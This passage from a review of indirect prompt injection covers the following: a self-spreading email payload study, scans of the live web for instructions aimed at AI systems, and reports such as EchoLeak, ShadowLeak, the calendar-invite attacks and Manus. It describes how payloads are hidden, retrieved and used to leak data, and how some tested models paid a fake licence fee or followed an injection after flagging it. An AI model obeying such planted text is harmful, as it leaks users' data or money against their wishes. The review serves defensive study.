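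Whether the message spreads depends on how many new mailboxes each affected one goes on to affect:

new mailboxes = assisted emails sent × success rate per email × share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant × share of drafts that users send without removing the payload

This calculation ignores repeated emails to the same person. With invented values of 100 emails, 20%, 30% and 50%, each mailbox would affect three others and the message would spread. If retrieval from a larger mailbox lowered the success rate from 20% to 0.2%, each mailbox would affect only 0.03 others on average and the message would soon die out. The last factor could be lower than 50% in Cohen and colleagues' design, because the payload added conspicuous sections to the end of the draft. Users would probably notice these sections if they read drafts before sending them, but they would not have the chance if the assistant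 sent emails itself.

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues tested whether the payload would survive repeated copying by passing it along chains of 20 employees. They supplied it to the model at every step so that retrieval could not fail. Gemini 1.5 Flash copied the instructions exactly and leaked at least one private item more than 90% of the time up to the 11th step, but by the 20th the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on the number of emails in the context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%. The scoring required an exact copy, so it may have missed altered copies that still worked. Copying errors were evidently not the main obstacle to the payload's spread with these models.

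Exact copying also makes the message easier to detect. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that looks for unusual similarity between the model's input and output. It caught every malicious case in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean ones. The filter would not stop most email injections, because a payload that only had to leak data once would not need to copy itself.

All of this took place in a laboratory, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the study as proof of feasibility, not as evidence of a worm on public email systems. *AgentWorm* (2026) calls the earlier settings synthetic or narrow and reports a self-replicating attack that spread between agents in a production-scale system. That is stronger evidence that agents can pass injections to one another, but it still doesn't show how often an email assistant would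 retrieve a self-spreading message from a mailbox of ordinary size.

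## Measurements of injected instructions on the live web

Researchers can search public web pages for injections, which they can't do with strangers' mailboxes. In most experiments on search agents, the researchers supplied the page containing the injection themselves. Researchers who scan the live web count the instructions that other people have planted, and record who planted them and what they were meant to make a model do. Some have also tested models on the pages they found.

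Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) published the most detailed scan, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. Site owners had written most of these instructions, and the main targets were programs that collect web text for AI companies.

### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

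The main source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of its October 2025 crawl, which covered 24.8 million hosts (a host is a website or a separately named part of one). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, partly by swapping other verbs and nouns into known attacks, then searched every page for them and found 27,860 matches.

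More than half of the matches were false alarms, because articles that explain prompt injection quote the same phrases that real attempts use. The researchers grouped matches that shared the same wording and position in the page, inspected the groups, and then checked the unresolved cases individually. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to a model and wasn't a quotation or an explanation. Of the Common Crawl matches, 12,075 (43%) passed. Two reviewers divided the work and cross-checked a sample of 200 from each other's share.

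The one exception was HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. The researchers counted every match in a header as genuine because such a phrase has no technical reason to be there.

They then added 3,312 instances from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that catalogue the servers they find by scanning the internet. The full collection of 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages is useful for describing injections. It can't show how common they are, because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan specifically for pages containing the phrases. The prevalence estimate therefore comes from Common Crawl alone:

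9,676 pages / 1,200,000,000 addresses ≈ 8.1 per million

That is one page in about 124,000. An agent that opened 20 random pages per task would encounter such a page in roughly one task in 6,200. Real agents don't choose pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and much higher rates beyond rank 100,000, so an agent that reads only well-known sites should encounter fewer of these pages. But job listings and shopping sites had elevated rates even among some of the popular domains, which matters for agents that apply for jobs or buy things.

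A few sites have a large effect on these counts. When the researchers grouped near-identical wordings into templates, 54 of the 363 templates covered 95% of all instances. One template, which asked for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, which told the model to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject, appeared on 540 pages, all on one host. A third, which asked the model to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half the hosts in the full collection. Almost the same number of hosts (1,017) sent an instruction in a header named X-LLM, so this template probably came from one server configuration copied about a thousand times.

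Khodayari and colleagues take the repetition as a sign that the practice is becoming routine, though they say their data doesn't show coordination. The repetition could also mean that people are copying a joke they have seen elsewhere.

### Who writes the instructions, and for what

In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 80.6% of the instances. Another 17.6% were in material that people submitted to a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Only 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. These 220 instances were on 127 pages, or fewer than one page in nine million.

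This last figure suggests that, at least in the forums and blogs that Common Crawl covers, few people have tried to inject commands by adding text to threads that already rank well, as researchers did in the experiments. It doesn't show how many have planted false claims there, because a false claim about a product contains none of the phrases used in the search.

The researchers assigned each instance one or more purposes, so the numbers below add up to more than 15,387.

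| Purpose | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Content protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't train on this text or reuse personal details |
| Bot detection | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend this product or cite this page |
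| Exfiltration | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions or a secret key |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. The most common template is a request for random numbers. One version adds a notice that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. A site owner who writes this is probably trying to spoil the data of a company that copies the site without permission. Whether that counts as an attack, and therefore the split between offensive and defensive injections, depends on one's view of scraping.

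Bot detection is also hard to classify. An employer may add a line to a job advertisement asking AI systems to open the application with a tell-tale phrase. For an applicant whose agent obeys, this is an indirect prompt injection, but the employer only wants to know whether a person wrote the application. Another 598 instances were honeypots, which ask the agent to do something that reveals its presence, such as contacting an address that records the visit.

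More dangerous requests were rare. There were 157 attempts to make a model run a command, such as one to delete files or database tables. Of the 13 attempts to exfiltrate data, nine targeted the developer's instructions and four targeted secrets such as API keys, which let software log in to a service. One page contained an instruction to email a copy of the model's prompt.

To find out how long injections last, Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among the pages with an archived copy, 93.1% already had an injection three months earlier, 77.3% six months earlier and 65.8% a year earlier. They conclude that injections are durable, but they started from pages that still had an injection in October 2025, which leaves out every injection that someone had already removed.

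The researchers found faster turnover when they reopened pages in January 2026. By then, 34% of the instructions in ordinary page elements had disappeared. Some had been in job advertisements that had closed or forms that had changed, and some sites may have shown the researchers' automated browser a different page. A job advertisement may last only a few weeks, while a header that a server adds to every page can stay in place for years.

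### Where the text sits

About half of the instances (7,887) were in HTTP headers. Another 1,996 were in structured data, which describes a page to search engines in machine-readable form. Code comments contained 675, and metadata, such as the description that appears when someone shares a link, contained 221. Together these places held 70% of all instances, and none of them are normally visible on the page.

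The other 4,608 were in ordinary elements such as paragraphs. The researchers could still find 2,939 of them in a browser and classified 92% of those as hidden. The most common ways of hiding the text were giving it nearly the same colour as its background, covering it with another element, placing it outside the visible area and shrinking it to a pixel or less. Many pages combined several of these.

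The 92% figure is probably somewhat too high. The contrast test counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Pale grey text can fail that test and still be readable. The test for text outside the visible area may also have counted text that a reader could reach by scrolling.

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found far more visible text in its March 2026 report, where visible plain text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%. Unit 42 used its own detection data, and its list of methods doesn't include headers. A filter that removed all invisible text would catch nearly everything in Khodayari and colleagues' collection but, on these figures, only about three fifths of Unit 42's.

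### How the format of a page changes compliance

An agent's software usually converts a web page before passing it to the model, so the model rarely receives the page as a person sees it. The conversion determines which hidden instructions reach the model and whether they still look hidden.

For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections that listed a £52 subscription and contained six instructions for AI assistants. One was a visible note. The others were in an HTML comment, an image description, an element styled not to display, white text on white, and a one-pixel element. A text extractor, which keeps a page's words but not its styling, dropped the comment and the image description. The other four instructions came through as ordinary text. A person would see a price of £52, but the model also received an instruction to say the subscription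 was free, with nothing to show that this line had been invisible.

Khodayari and colleagues tested the effect of format on a larger scale. They sampled 100 distinct injections from their collection, each with the page it came from, then gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. The plain text version had all markup removed, the HTML version kept tags, styling and comments, and the raw response added the server's headers to the HTML. The fourth format, a snapshot, was a structured outline of the page as a browser renders it. The researchers read the answers from all 5,200 runs to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page.

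The last column below is recalculated from their figures and leaves out the runs that failed.

| Format | Followed the injection (%) | Failed with an error (%) | Followed, among completed runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Snapshot | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| HTML | 1.1 | 20.3 | 1.4 |
| Raw response | 0.2 | 25.8 | 0.3 |

Khodayari and colleagues think that markup protects models because an instruction inside a comment, or next to styling that makes it invisible, gives the model evidence that the author didn't intend people to read it. Converting the page to plain text removes that evidence and leaves the instruction among the page's ordinary sentences. The conversion makes the page shorter and reduces the computation needed to process it, but it also makes a hidden instruction look more legitimate.

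The low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading because some models couldn't process those versions. Markup makes a page much longer, and a page that exceeds a model's input limit produces an error instead of a summary. These errors lower the measured rate without showing that the model resisted the injection. Excluding the failed runs raises the rate for raw responses only from 0.2% to about 0.3%, so errors alone don't explain the gap with plain text. This correction may be too small, since small models had the most trouble with long inputs and were also the most likely to follow the injection.

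The comparison is also harder to interpret because plain text leaves out headers and usually comments, so an injection placed in either would never have reached the model when it was left out. The published rates don't separate these cases from those where the model read the instruction and ignored it, so compliance on plain text was probably higher than 3.9% among runs where the text did arrive. The snapshot has a similar problem, because an outline of the rendered page may omit elements that the browser doesn't display.

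Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the injection in 8.0% of plain-text runs. The paper reports rates between 2.4% and 3.4% for every other group. Across all four formats, the two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6%. Only 200 of those runs used plain text, and a rate of at least 2.4% there means that all five failures were on plain text, at a rate of 2.5%. For an application that strips markup before calling one of these models, 2.5% is a better estimate than 0.6%.

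The closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for small models. In six runs, the model identified the injected instruction but followed it anyway, for instance warning the user about the page and then switching to German as instructed.

These rates come from a model with no tools summarizing each page once, and the injected instructions had usually been written with little effort. Many of them asked for something silly, such as random numbers. A model might follow such a request more readily than one to delete files, or less readily because it looks like spam. GPT-5.4 also predates the GPT-6 series. The experiment is good evidence that format matters, but weak evidence of how current agents would respond to a carefully written attack.

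### Other scans of the public web

Google's threat intelligence researchers published a search of Common Crawl in April 2026. They looked for well-known injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent behind each match, then checked the results by hand. They found that most matches were educational material about prompt injection.

The genuine cases included pranks, attempts to promote a business, and requests that AI systems leave the site alone. Some site owners only wanted AI summaries to include extra context for readers. One page was designed to lure agents to a second page that would send them endless text. Google used "malicious" only for attempts to steal data or destroy files. It found few attempts at theft, and the one example it showed was a site owner's experiment. Attackers didn't seem to be using the more advanced exfiltration methods that security researchers had published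 in 2025.

The researchers repeated the search on several crawls and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The report doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl also doesn't collect the same pages each time, so some of the change could come from the sample. The rise is consistent with growing interest, as Google says, but three months is a short period for establishing a trend.

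Two later scans looked at places where a site can address AI systems directly. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents. The scan found 7,959 sites with a header written for AI systems, and 7,271 of those headers only pointed to another resource. Only 30 sites tried to inject instructions, and 22 of those attempts were pranks.

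Even a header containing an instruction to take a real action may not be an attack. One contained an instruction for agents to run a command as part of a supposed security check. According to ilSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*, the header belonged to a research project's honeypot, and the command would have downloaded a legitimate tool that looks for exposed passwords and unsafe settings.

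Andrews also tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models saw the test headers during everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was online, but did not act on them by default. In nine further runs, the user also asked the models to do whatever the site asked, and they followed the headers' instructions in seven. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the earlier point that users often delegate authority to outside text, and it shows that a broadly worded request can extend that authority to a header the user will never see.

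The other place is llms.txt, a proposed file in which a website describes itself to language models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covered 584,107 such files. Search Engine Journal's *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds* reports that ten files met the strictest test for instructions to the model. Four of these, or about seven per million files, were genuine injections, all placed deliberately to make a point. That rate is close to the one Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages, although the two searches used different tests. Signals Corps found two attempts in the files of 113,457 sites, or about 18 per million. The counts in the two llms.txt studies are too small for the difference between their rates to mean much.

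### Pages that security companies found

Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler have each described individual pages in detail. All three sell products meant to block such pages, so they have an interest in making the threat look serious. The pages are real, but the companies' judgements about intent and severity call for more caution.

Unit 42 described 12 live cases and 22 techniques for building or hiding a payload. It rated severity by how much damage an instruction would do if an agent carried it out. A hidden line telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if its writer was joking and no agent that visits the page has a database. Irrelevant output was the most common intent, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2%. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages these shares represent, and it gives two different figures for attempts to get past content moderation, 9.5%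 in the text and 5.5% in a chart.

The most deliberate of Unit 42's cases was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Some used tiny or transparent text, some were in other languages, and some appeared only when a script assembled them after the page had loaded. Labels in the code identified each layer by its method. The attacker had clearly put work into the page and stood to make money from it, while most of the instructions in the scans show less sign of effort or financial motive. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an advertisement checker in actual use.

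Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten pages that Forcepoint had found by April 2026. One page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contained instructions to delete what looked like a backup folder. Several seem less serious, such as instructions to write a poem about corn if the model refused to discuss the page, or to scatter the word "cows" through any summary. One page included both a demand for an API key and an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

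Sewani argues that the same wording on several domains points to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues' much larger collection also contains many repeated templates, but they found no evidence of coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and concluded that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

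The companies' lists overlap, so they can't be added together. The $5,000 PayPal page is in both Forcepoint's and Unit 42's reports. A page that tries to make agents buy running shoes is in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's lists, and Zscaler treats it as part of a larger operation.

### Two campaigns that also targeted search results

Most of the pages in these reports depended on an agent happening to visit them. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by early July 2026, describes two campaigns in which the attackers also used search poisoning to bring agents to their hidden instructions.

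The first campaign used a website that posed as documentation for a Python library. The attacker filled the page with keywords that a programmer might search for when an installation fails. In text positioned off the screen, the attacker claimed that the programmer needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and repeated the claim in the page's structured data with a link for paying by card. The site could also take payment in cryptocurrency and then generate a fake key. It showed human visitors the same payment options, so the attacker could profit from them too.

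Zscaler found the page at the top of the search results for the library's name. Ranking first for an invented name is easy because hardly anyone else uses it. Getting a programmer or an agent to search for that name is harder. Ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar websites may have helped with that. SC Media reports that the other sites also asked for small payments, for example to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis.

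Zscaler then built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox without real money. Four of them (15%) made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The two Llama models date from 2024. Because the 15% is a share of models, it doesn't show how often any of the four would pay if the test were repeated. The test also doesn't show how agents that need approval before they spend money would behave. It can only show that some models would pay under those sandbox conditions, though Zscaler calls the result "measurable real-world impact".

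The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told models that the fake site was authoritative and should come first in answers to searches such as one for the DeBank login page. No model accepted the fake site when the official one was also provided. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. This agrees with the experiments on search agents, in which accurate sources often outweighed a single false one.

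There is no clear evidence that either campaign earned money from agents. The first campaign's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier schemes. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, nevertheless says that the campaigns caused financial losses. The monitor labels that summary AI-generated, and Zscaler's report documents no such losses.

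### What the scans miss

Because the scans search for known phrases, they mostly find crude instructions. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their instances try to replace the model's task directly rather than persuade it subtly, but most of their search phrases were such commands, so subtler text would rarely have matched. Google's finding that the injections were unsophisticated has the same weakness. In tests by Chen and colleagues, false statements in web pages worked better than orders to the model, and a phrase search would miss nearly all such statements.

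A phrase search can also miss disguised instructions, such as those written in other languages, encoded, broken up by invisible characters between the letters, or placed inside images. It can miss text that a script assembles in the browser, because the archived page contains only the script. The military glasses page used most of these methods. It also contained simpler versions of the same instruction, which a scan might have caught, but a more careful attacker could leave those out.

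A site can also show one page to AI agents and another to everyone else. Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself, so such a site could send it the harmless version. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the crawler as one. These sites have the information they would need to serve bots different content, but the headers don't show that they do so.

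The scans include almost no pages that require a login, so they miss most social media, which Google set aside for a separate study. This matters because attackers can post text on a popular social media site without owning it, and because personal agents often work inside their users' accounts. For these reasons, eight pages per million is a minimum for openly worded English instructions on the public web. The scans cannot be used to estimate how many other injected instructions exist.

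These measurements also don't record any victims. Finding them would require comparing the pages agents opened with what the agents did next, and only the companies and users who run the agents have those records.

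## Vulnerability and incident reports on email and other messages

Outsiders can't scan private inboxes the way researchers scan the web, so most public evidence about injections in email comes from individual cases. Some are demonstrations, in which researchers attack a real product, normally with accounts they control, and report the flaw to its maker. Others are emails that criminals sent to real people, which show that somebody tried the method but not that it worked. Confirming a loss requires evidence that an assistant acted on the message and that somebody lost data or money as a result.

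Published accounts sometimes blur these differences. IDM's 2025 article *Threat Spotlight* reports that analysts at the email security company Barracuda have found attacks with malicious prompts hidden in ordinary-looking emails. But its example is a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that researchers had reported and Microsoft had already fixed. A reader could easily mistake what the flaw allowed for what criminals had done.

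### EchoLeak, from the email to the leak

That flaw closely resembles EchoLeak, the best-documented case of an injection delivered by email. EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chat history. The startup Aim Security spent about three months learning how Copilot worked, then found a way to steal data from it with a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim's own account. EchoLeak is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

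The attack begins when an email from outside the company arrives in an employee's mailbox. Microsoft's classifier, meant to keep injections away from the model, missed this one because the email read like a request to a human colleague. Ravia says such classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real injections are scarce and an injection can be about almost any subject, in any tone or language.

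Nothing more happens until the employee asks Copilot a question, for example about the company's leave policy. Copilot then searches the employee's mail and documents, and the attacker's email has to be among the results. Ravia expected that Copilot would not reliably retrieve an email about one subject, even if the attacker had studied what the victim was likely to ask. Aim instead sent a long email covering many workplace subjects, so that different parts of it could match different questions. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't report how often. The second boundary failed at this step because Copilot put a stranger's email into the same context as the company's internal documents.

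The payload instructed Copilot to put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address. The stranger had no right to read that information, but Copilot had the employee's access. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The data at risk was limited to what was in Copilot's context, which was less than everything the employee could open. It included the chat history, any documents Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation.

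Copilot couldn't send email, so the data had to leave through its answer. Microsoft removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but the filter didn't recognise every way of writing a link. A link still required a click, so Aim made Copilot include an image, which a browser loads automatically from a given address. The Copilot page allowed images only from approved domains. One of them belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other addresses, and it passed the image request, with the stolen data in the address, to the attacker's server.

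The email also contained a request that its recipient not mention it, and Copilot left the email out of its answer. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) say the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

Each safeguard could stop simpler attacks. According to Reddy and Gujral, the classifier would have flagged a crude command to Copilot. The link filter removed ordinary links, and the list of domains blocked direct requests to the attacker's server. The attack needed a gap in every safeguard, so closing any one gap would have blocked this path, though Aim says it found several other paths.

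EchoLeak is usually described as a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they do still have to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Copilot scans emails in the background, which suggests that the victim didn't even have to use it. But Ravia, and Reddy and Gujral, describe a search that starts when the employee asks a question. The difference affects the exposure rate, since a search retrieves only emails that match a question.

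### What Microsoft changed

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May and finished the fix on its own servers that month, so customers didn't have to install anything. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for a fix of this kind. He said it took that long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain an unfamiliar type of flaw to them.

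Microsoft told Goldman only that it had updated its products and was adding further layers of defence. Reddy and Gujral mention two reported changes. Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content, which can remove the attacker's address before the model can copy it. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. These options address the mixing of outside and internal text more directly, but they make Copilot less useful, because an employee who asks about a customer's order may well want an answer that draws on the customer's emails.

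Reddy and Gujral also list which defences should stop which steps of the attack. They say in one place that the list reflects their tests, but elsewhere they say that they ran no experiments and never reproduced the attack, so the list is best read as reasoning about the design. Neither they nor Ravia says whether Microsoft changed the Teams service.

Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Both scores measure how much damage the flaw could do and how easily an attacker could reach it, not how often anyone used it. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and it was in the best position to know because Copilot runs on its servers. But neither Ravia nor Goldman explains what records Microsoft checked.

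### Other ways for the data to leave

In EchoLeak, the stolen data left through the employee's own browser, so a stricter list of approved domains could have stopped it. The 2025 ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent did not use the user's browser. The security company Radware emailed visually hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to the agent. The instructions told the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and open a web address containing that information. BeyondMachines explains that the agent made this request from OpenAI's cloud, where neither the user's computer nor the employer's network monitoring could detect it.

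Radware reported success in 100% of repeated tests, which is stronger evidence than one successful run because it makes a lucky result unlikely. How much stronger depends on the number of runs. If an attack works in all of 10 runs, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The researchers also chose the email, the mailbox and the task, and could refine their instructions until they worked, so even a true rate of 100% would apply only to runs under similar conditions.

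An attacker can also use a legitimate service to collect stolen data. PromptArmor tested the assistant in Superhuman, an email program, by asking it to summarise recent mail. One malicious email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical information, to the attacker's Google Form. Many businesses use Google Forms, so a rule that blocks only unfamiliar websites probably wouldn't stop this. Superhuman fixed the flaw promptly.

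Blocking one way for data to leave doesn't stop malicious emails from reaching the agent. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports another vulnerability, which Radware described in January 2026. It affected ChatGPT's connections to outside accounts, including Gmail, and an incoming email could again carry the hidden instructions.

### Calendar invitations

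An attacker who sends a calendar invitation only has to choose a date the user is likely to ask about, rather than guess the subject of a question. In August 2025, researchers demonstrated such an attack on Google's assistant, Gemini, by putting an instruction in the title of an event. It took effect when the user asked a routine question about the day's schedule. According to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, the researchers got Gemini to leak emails and control smart-home devices, and Google says it has fixed the flaw. The harm need not involve data, since an assistant that can operate a boiler or open the blinds gives an attacker some control over a building.

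The method also worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT. In September 2025, a researcher named Miyamura demonstrated a calendar invitation that made it leak private email. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* quotes Miyamura's claim that the attacker needed only the victim's email address. The demonstration came the same week OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's support for outside tools through the Model Context Protocol.

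In January 2026, the company Miggo Security reported a second attack on Gemini. Malwarebytes (2026) describes a calendar invitation with instructions in the event's description. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, Gemini created a new calendar event and wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into it. Anyone who could see that event could then read the summary. Gemini didn't have to open a web page, load an image or send an email, so controls on those actions would not have stopped the leak. Forbidding event creation would be awkward, because people often ask calendar assistants to create events.

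The January attack appeared about five months after the first one, and the two used different fields of the invitation and different actions. The second attack suggests that developers who fix one reported path still have to check every other tool the assistant can use after reading a stranger's text. Because the attacks differed, the second doesn't prove that Google's earlier fix failed.

### A warning that came too late

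The Manus case, which Salt Labs reported in autumn 2026, involved running code rather than leaking data. Manus is a general-purpose agent that users can connect to Gmail. When Salt Labs emailed it a plain hidden instruction, Manus warned the user of the danger. But the researchers concluded that it had already begun to follow the instruction when a separate safeguard interrupted it.

TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Salt Labs then disguised the instruction so that Manus decoded and ran it before the safeguard reacted. Manus warned the user only afterwards. If an agent has already sent a file by the time it warns the user, they can change their passwords or call the security team, but they can't get the file back.

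The test program was a harmless line of code that ran on the server, in the agent's own working environment, which proved that text from an email could be run as code. Salt Labs didn't show that the program could reach other customers' data or take over the user's Gmail account. It reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

### Emails that criminals sent

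Criminals have put instructions for AI systems into real phishing emails since at least September 2025. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes one found by the security company StrongestLayer, a fake Booking.com invoice sent on 6 September. Hidden text contained instructions for any language model checking the email to classify it as benign, along with a ready-made low-risk assessment. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022 and downloaded a file containing similar text for AI scanners. The attackers evidently expected AI scanning at more than one stage, but StrongestLayer offered no evidence that any scanner had followed the instructions.

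The hidden text in that email was meant for a security product, but a sample that Barracuda published on 7 October 2026 targeted the recipient's own assistant. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the email looked like internal correspondence, with the recipient's own address as the sender, and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge senders by reputation. Its attachment was password-protected, which often prevents security software from inspecting a file, but the recipient could easily open it with the password given in the text. If the recipient had overlooked the email, the hidden instructions could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent.

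This attack only requires the assistant to produce a misleading summary, because the person then performs the harmful step. Unlike in EchoLeak, the assistant doesn't have to send anything or read other files, so limiting its permissions would do little to stop the attack. People may also trust their assistant's summary more than an email from a stranger, although Barracuda didn't test that.

Barracuda described a similar invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task to its summary, about changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who followed the summary could send the next payment to the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's account doesn't specify which assistants either email would have worked on, whether anyone tested this, or how widespread the campaign was.

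The evidence that the technique can work is stronger than the evidence that it has worked for criminals. IT Brew cites a July 2025 report of invisible text that inserted a false security alert into an email summary. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a more recent laboratory test in which hidden text controlled a summariser that had no protection against injections.

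### Hidden text without instructions

Much of the hidden text in phishing emails contains no instructions. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described two examples in May 2026. One was a fake warning about a cloud storage account, with text from a genuine Adidas newsletter hidden in font size zero. The other posed as a message about health insurance and contained a scene from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. In both cases the attacker apparently hoped that a mail filter would give weight to the harmless text and classify the message as safe.

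Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but it falls outside the definition used here because no text tells a model to do anything. It is closer to planting false evidence, and older filters that count words are vulnerable to it too. A detector trained to recognise commands would not flag a newsletter about running shoes, but a filter that compares the visible text with the full text could catch both kinds of attack.

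Sublime's own system caught both emails, using signs such as brand impersonation, suspicious links and a first-time sender. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", but could imagine it working elsewhere. A filter company can easily miss a successful attack, because its analysts may never see a message that its system wrongly passes as safe. Wescott had seen a few dozen distinct cases in the week of the interview. The openly worded commands familiar from news stories made up less than 1% of what Sublime saw, though Bertiger and Wescott don't say what this is a percentage of.

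A count of emails with hidden text can easily be mistaken for a count of injections, as Microsoft's experience shows. Microsoft researchers built a search for emails containing a range of invisible characters that security researchers had used to hide instructions from people but not from models. The first version kept flagging emails with the emojis for the English, Scottish and Welsh flags, which use the same characters. After the researchers excluded those emojis, the search flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

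The sixtyfold rise came mostly from a phishing campaign rather than from attacks on AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined a sample of the flagged messages and found no hidden instructions. The campaign, which offered business loans and accounted for about 96% of the flagged messages, had inserted single invisible characters into words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise them. Microsoft's other checks, such as the reputation of the sender and the links, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters.

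eSecurity Planet's *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* describes another large campaign, which Barracuda reported in July 2026. The table compares the five cases by what the attackers hid.

| Who reported it | What the attackers hid | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| StrongestLayer, September 2025 | An instruction to rate the email as benign | One email described |
| Sublime, May 2026 | Newsletter text and fiction | A few dozen distinct cases in a week |
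| Barracuda, July 2026 | Harmless-looking text | More than a million emails |
| Microsoft, September 2026 | Invisible characters inside ordinary words | Up to 2.37 million emails a day |
| Barracuda, October 2026 | Instructions for the recipient's assistant | Not given |

Both counts in the millions come from campaigns against mail filters, which had no reported instructions for an assistant. They measure the number of messages, not the number of people deceived. For the two cases that did contain instructions, no figures are available to estimate how common such attacks are. At most, these reports show that criminals know about prompt injection and have begun to use it.

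### Confirmed victims

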